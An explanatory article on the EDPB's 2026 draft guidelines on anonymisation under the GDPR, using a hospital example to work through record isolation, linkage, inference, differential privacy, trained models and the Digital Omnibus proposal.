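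The guidelines are still a draft. The EDPB accepted comments until 30 October 2026, and the final version will replace an opinion from 2014. The law firm Sidley expects the final version to keep much of the draft, as has usually happened with earlier guidelines (*EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026).

The draft takes account of a September 2025 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice, *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors and passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The Court held that such data can be personal for an organisation able to identify the people but anonymous for one that isn't. The SRB still had to tell the commenters which organisations would receive their comments, because the data was personal for the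 SRB when it collected them.

Whether the hospital's records count as anonymous once shared depends largely on what the recipient does with them. If the hospital sends records without names to a research institute that sets its own purposes, the EDPB judges anonymity by whether the institute can identify the patients. If it sends them to a cloud provider that trains a model on its behalf, the test is whether the hospital can identify them. It can, so the provider is handling personal data. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, calls this striking because the SRB case was also about sharing data with a company that worked on the agency's behalf.

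A contract that forbids the institute from re-identifying anyone can support the case for anonymity, but the EDPB does not treat it like a legal ban. The EDPB also warns against assuming that recipients have no motive to identify anyone, since motives can change and identification can happen by accident.

### The three criteria

The EDPB's technical test has three criteria:

- **No record isolation:** the data contains no combination of values that is unique to one person.
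- **No linkage:** nobody can link a record to one in another dataset that certainly or very probably belongs to the same person.
- **No inference:** nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person from the data.

Data that meets all three can count as anonymous. If it fails one, it may still qualify, but the hospital then has to examine whether the failure lets someone single out a real person. The hospital can assume that anyone might use any known technique, which is simpler and more cautious, or it can assess what each likely recipient could do.

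Under the third criterion, a conclusion is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights or interests, relies on the data in question, and doesn't follow from general knowledge or facts about the wider population. In one of the EDPB's examples, a bank's old loan records show that people with certain attributes often fail to repay. The bank can use this pattern to judge a new applicant, but the inference doesn't count against the records' anonymity because the applicant was never in them.

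The EDPB suggests testing whether an inference about a person comes from their own record or from the population by producing the output twice, once with their record in the original data and once without it. If the inference works equally well both times, it comes from the population. Differential privacy uses the same comparison, but it limits the difference for every possible person and attack.

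### Applying the criteria to a 1% sample

Suppose the hospital publishes the full records of a random 1% of its patients, without names. If each record has 20 attributes, nearly all of the roughly 100 records will be unique in the file, so the sample fails the first criterion. Removing records makes this criterion harder to meet. If 30 other patients have the same values as Ann, she is one of 31 in the full dataset, but a 1% sample that includes her record has a 74% chance of including none of the others.

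Lookalikes could still make a match uncertain in the further analysis, but few patients have 30 others who match them on 20 attributes. A voter list or a colleague's knowledge will link some records to real people, so the sample also fails the second criterion. It fails the third because a colleague who finds Ann's record can read her diagnosis, which he couldn't do if the hospital had left her record out.

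The 9,900 patients left out are well protected, but this doesn't make the published file anonymous. The EDPB requires the likelihood of re-identification to be insignificant for every person included, and it can consider an attack successful even if it works against only one of them.

A restricted release has a better chance of counting as anonymous than a public one. In one of the EDPB's examples, a research institute holds a table with each patient's sex, year of birth, shortened postcode and diagnosis. A friend who knew that a patient was in the table might be able to find the diagnosis. But the institute controls access closely, so it concludes that nobody likely to obtain the table would know who is in it. A hospital that puts a file on the internet can't use this argument, because patients' friends and colleagues can download the file.

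### Applying the criteria to a differentially private release

Suppose the hospital publishes the number of cases in each age band, with noise that gives every patient differential privacy at ε = 0.1. The table contains no individual records to isolate or link, so only the third criterion remains in question. Exact counts could fail it, because if every patient over 90 had the disease, anyone who knew a patient of that age would learn her diagnosis.

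With noise at ε = 0.1, any inference about a patient's diagnosis works almost as well without her record. The table may still show that the disease is common after age 90, and people may use this to guess her diagnosis, but the EDPB would treat that as information about the population. The hospital therefore has a strong case that the table is anonymous.

The case for relying on differential privacy weakens as ε grows. Someone has to decide how much difference a patient's record may make, because the EDPB refers to a "significantly different" belief after seeing the data, which doesn't correspond to any particular ε. A guarantee as weak as ε = 5 can't show by itself that the risk is insignificant, so the hospital would also need evidence from test attacks on the model.

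The EDPB defines a record as all the data known to relate to one person, even if it fills several rows of a table. The ε relevant for the legal test is therefore the one per patient, not per visit.

Another advantage of differential privacy is that the limit ε sets stays the same as new outside data becomes available. The EDPB expects AI agents to make it easier to find and combine information about people, and data that was anonymous when the hospital published it can become personal again. The EDPB therefore recommends regular reassessment, and each new source of outside data could change the result for the 1% sample.

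### Trained models

In its Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the EDPB concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, so regulators have to assess each one separately. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set, or obtain it through queries, is insignificant, given the means reasonably likely to be used. Relevant evidence includes how the developer limited the training data, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, and how well the model resists attacks.

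The EDPB's 2026 draft treats querying a model to learn something new about a person as a form of inference. It also covers membership inference and gives the example of a dataset that reveals that someone belongs to a rowing club.

If the hospital trains on 2,000 patients without differential privacy, it relies mainly on attack tests to argue for anonymity. In another of the EDPB's examples, an attacker correctly infers one employee's salary but can't tell which of his guesses is right, so the attack doesn't count as effective. An attack that identifies one unusual patient with high confidence would count, even if it did no better than guessing for everyone else. The legal test is another reason to score attacks by their true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, and to check the most exposed patients individually.

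Making data anonymous is itself a use of personal data, so the hospital needs a legal basis for it and an exception that permits the use of health data. The hospital also has to tell patients what it is doing and keep a record of its tests. Even if the released table or model is anonymous, the GDPR still applies to the patient files that the hospital keeps.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that one amendment would have established that data is not necessarily personal even if it could be used to identify someone. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, warned that this would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

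The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, which means replacing names and other identifiers with codes. Negotiations between the institutions can begin only once the European Parliament has its own position. On 7 December 2026, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in its article *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament had paused its talks because of divisions within its largest group, the EPP. For now, the existing definition applies, as the Court interpreted it in *EDPS v SRB*.
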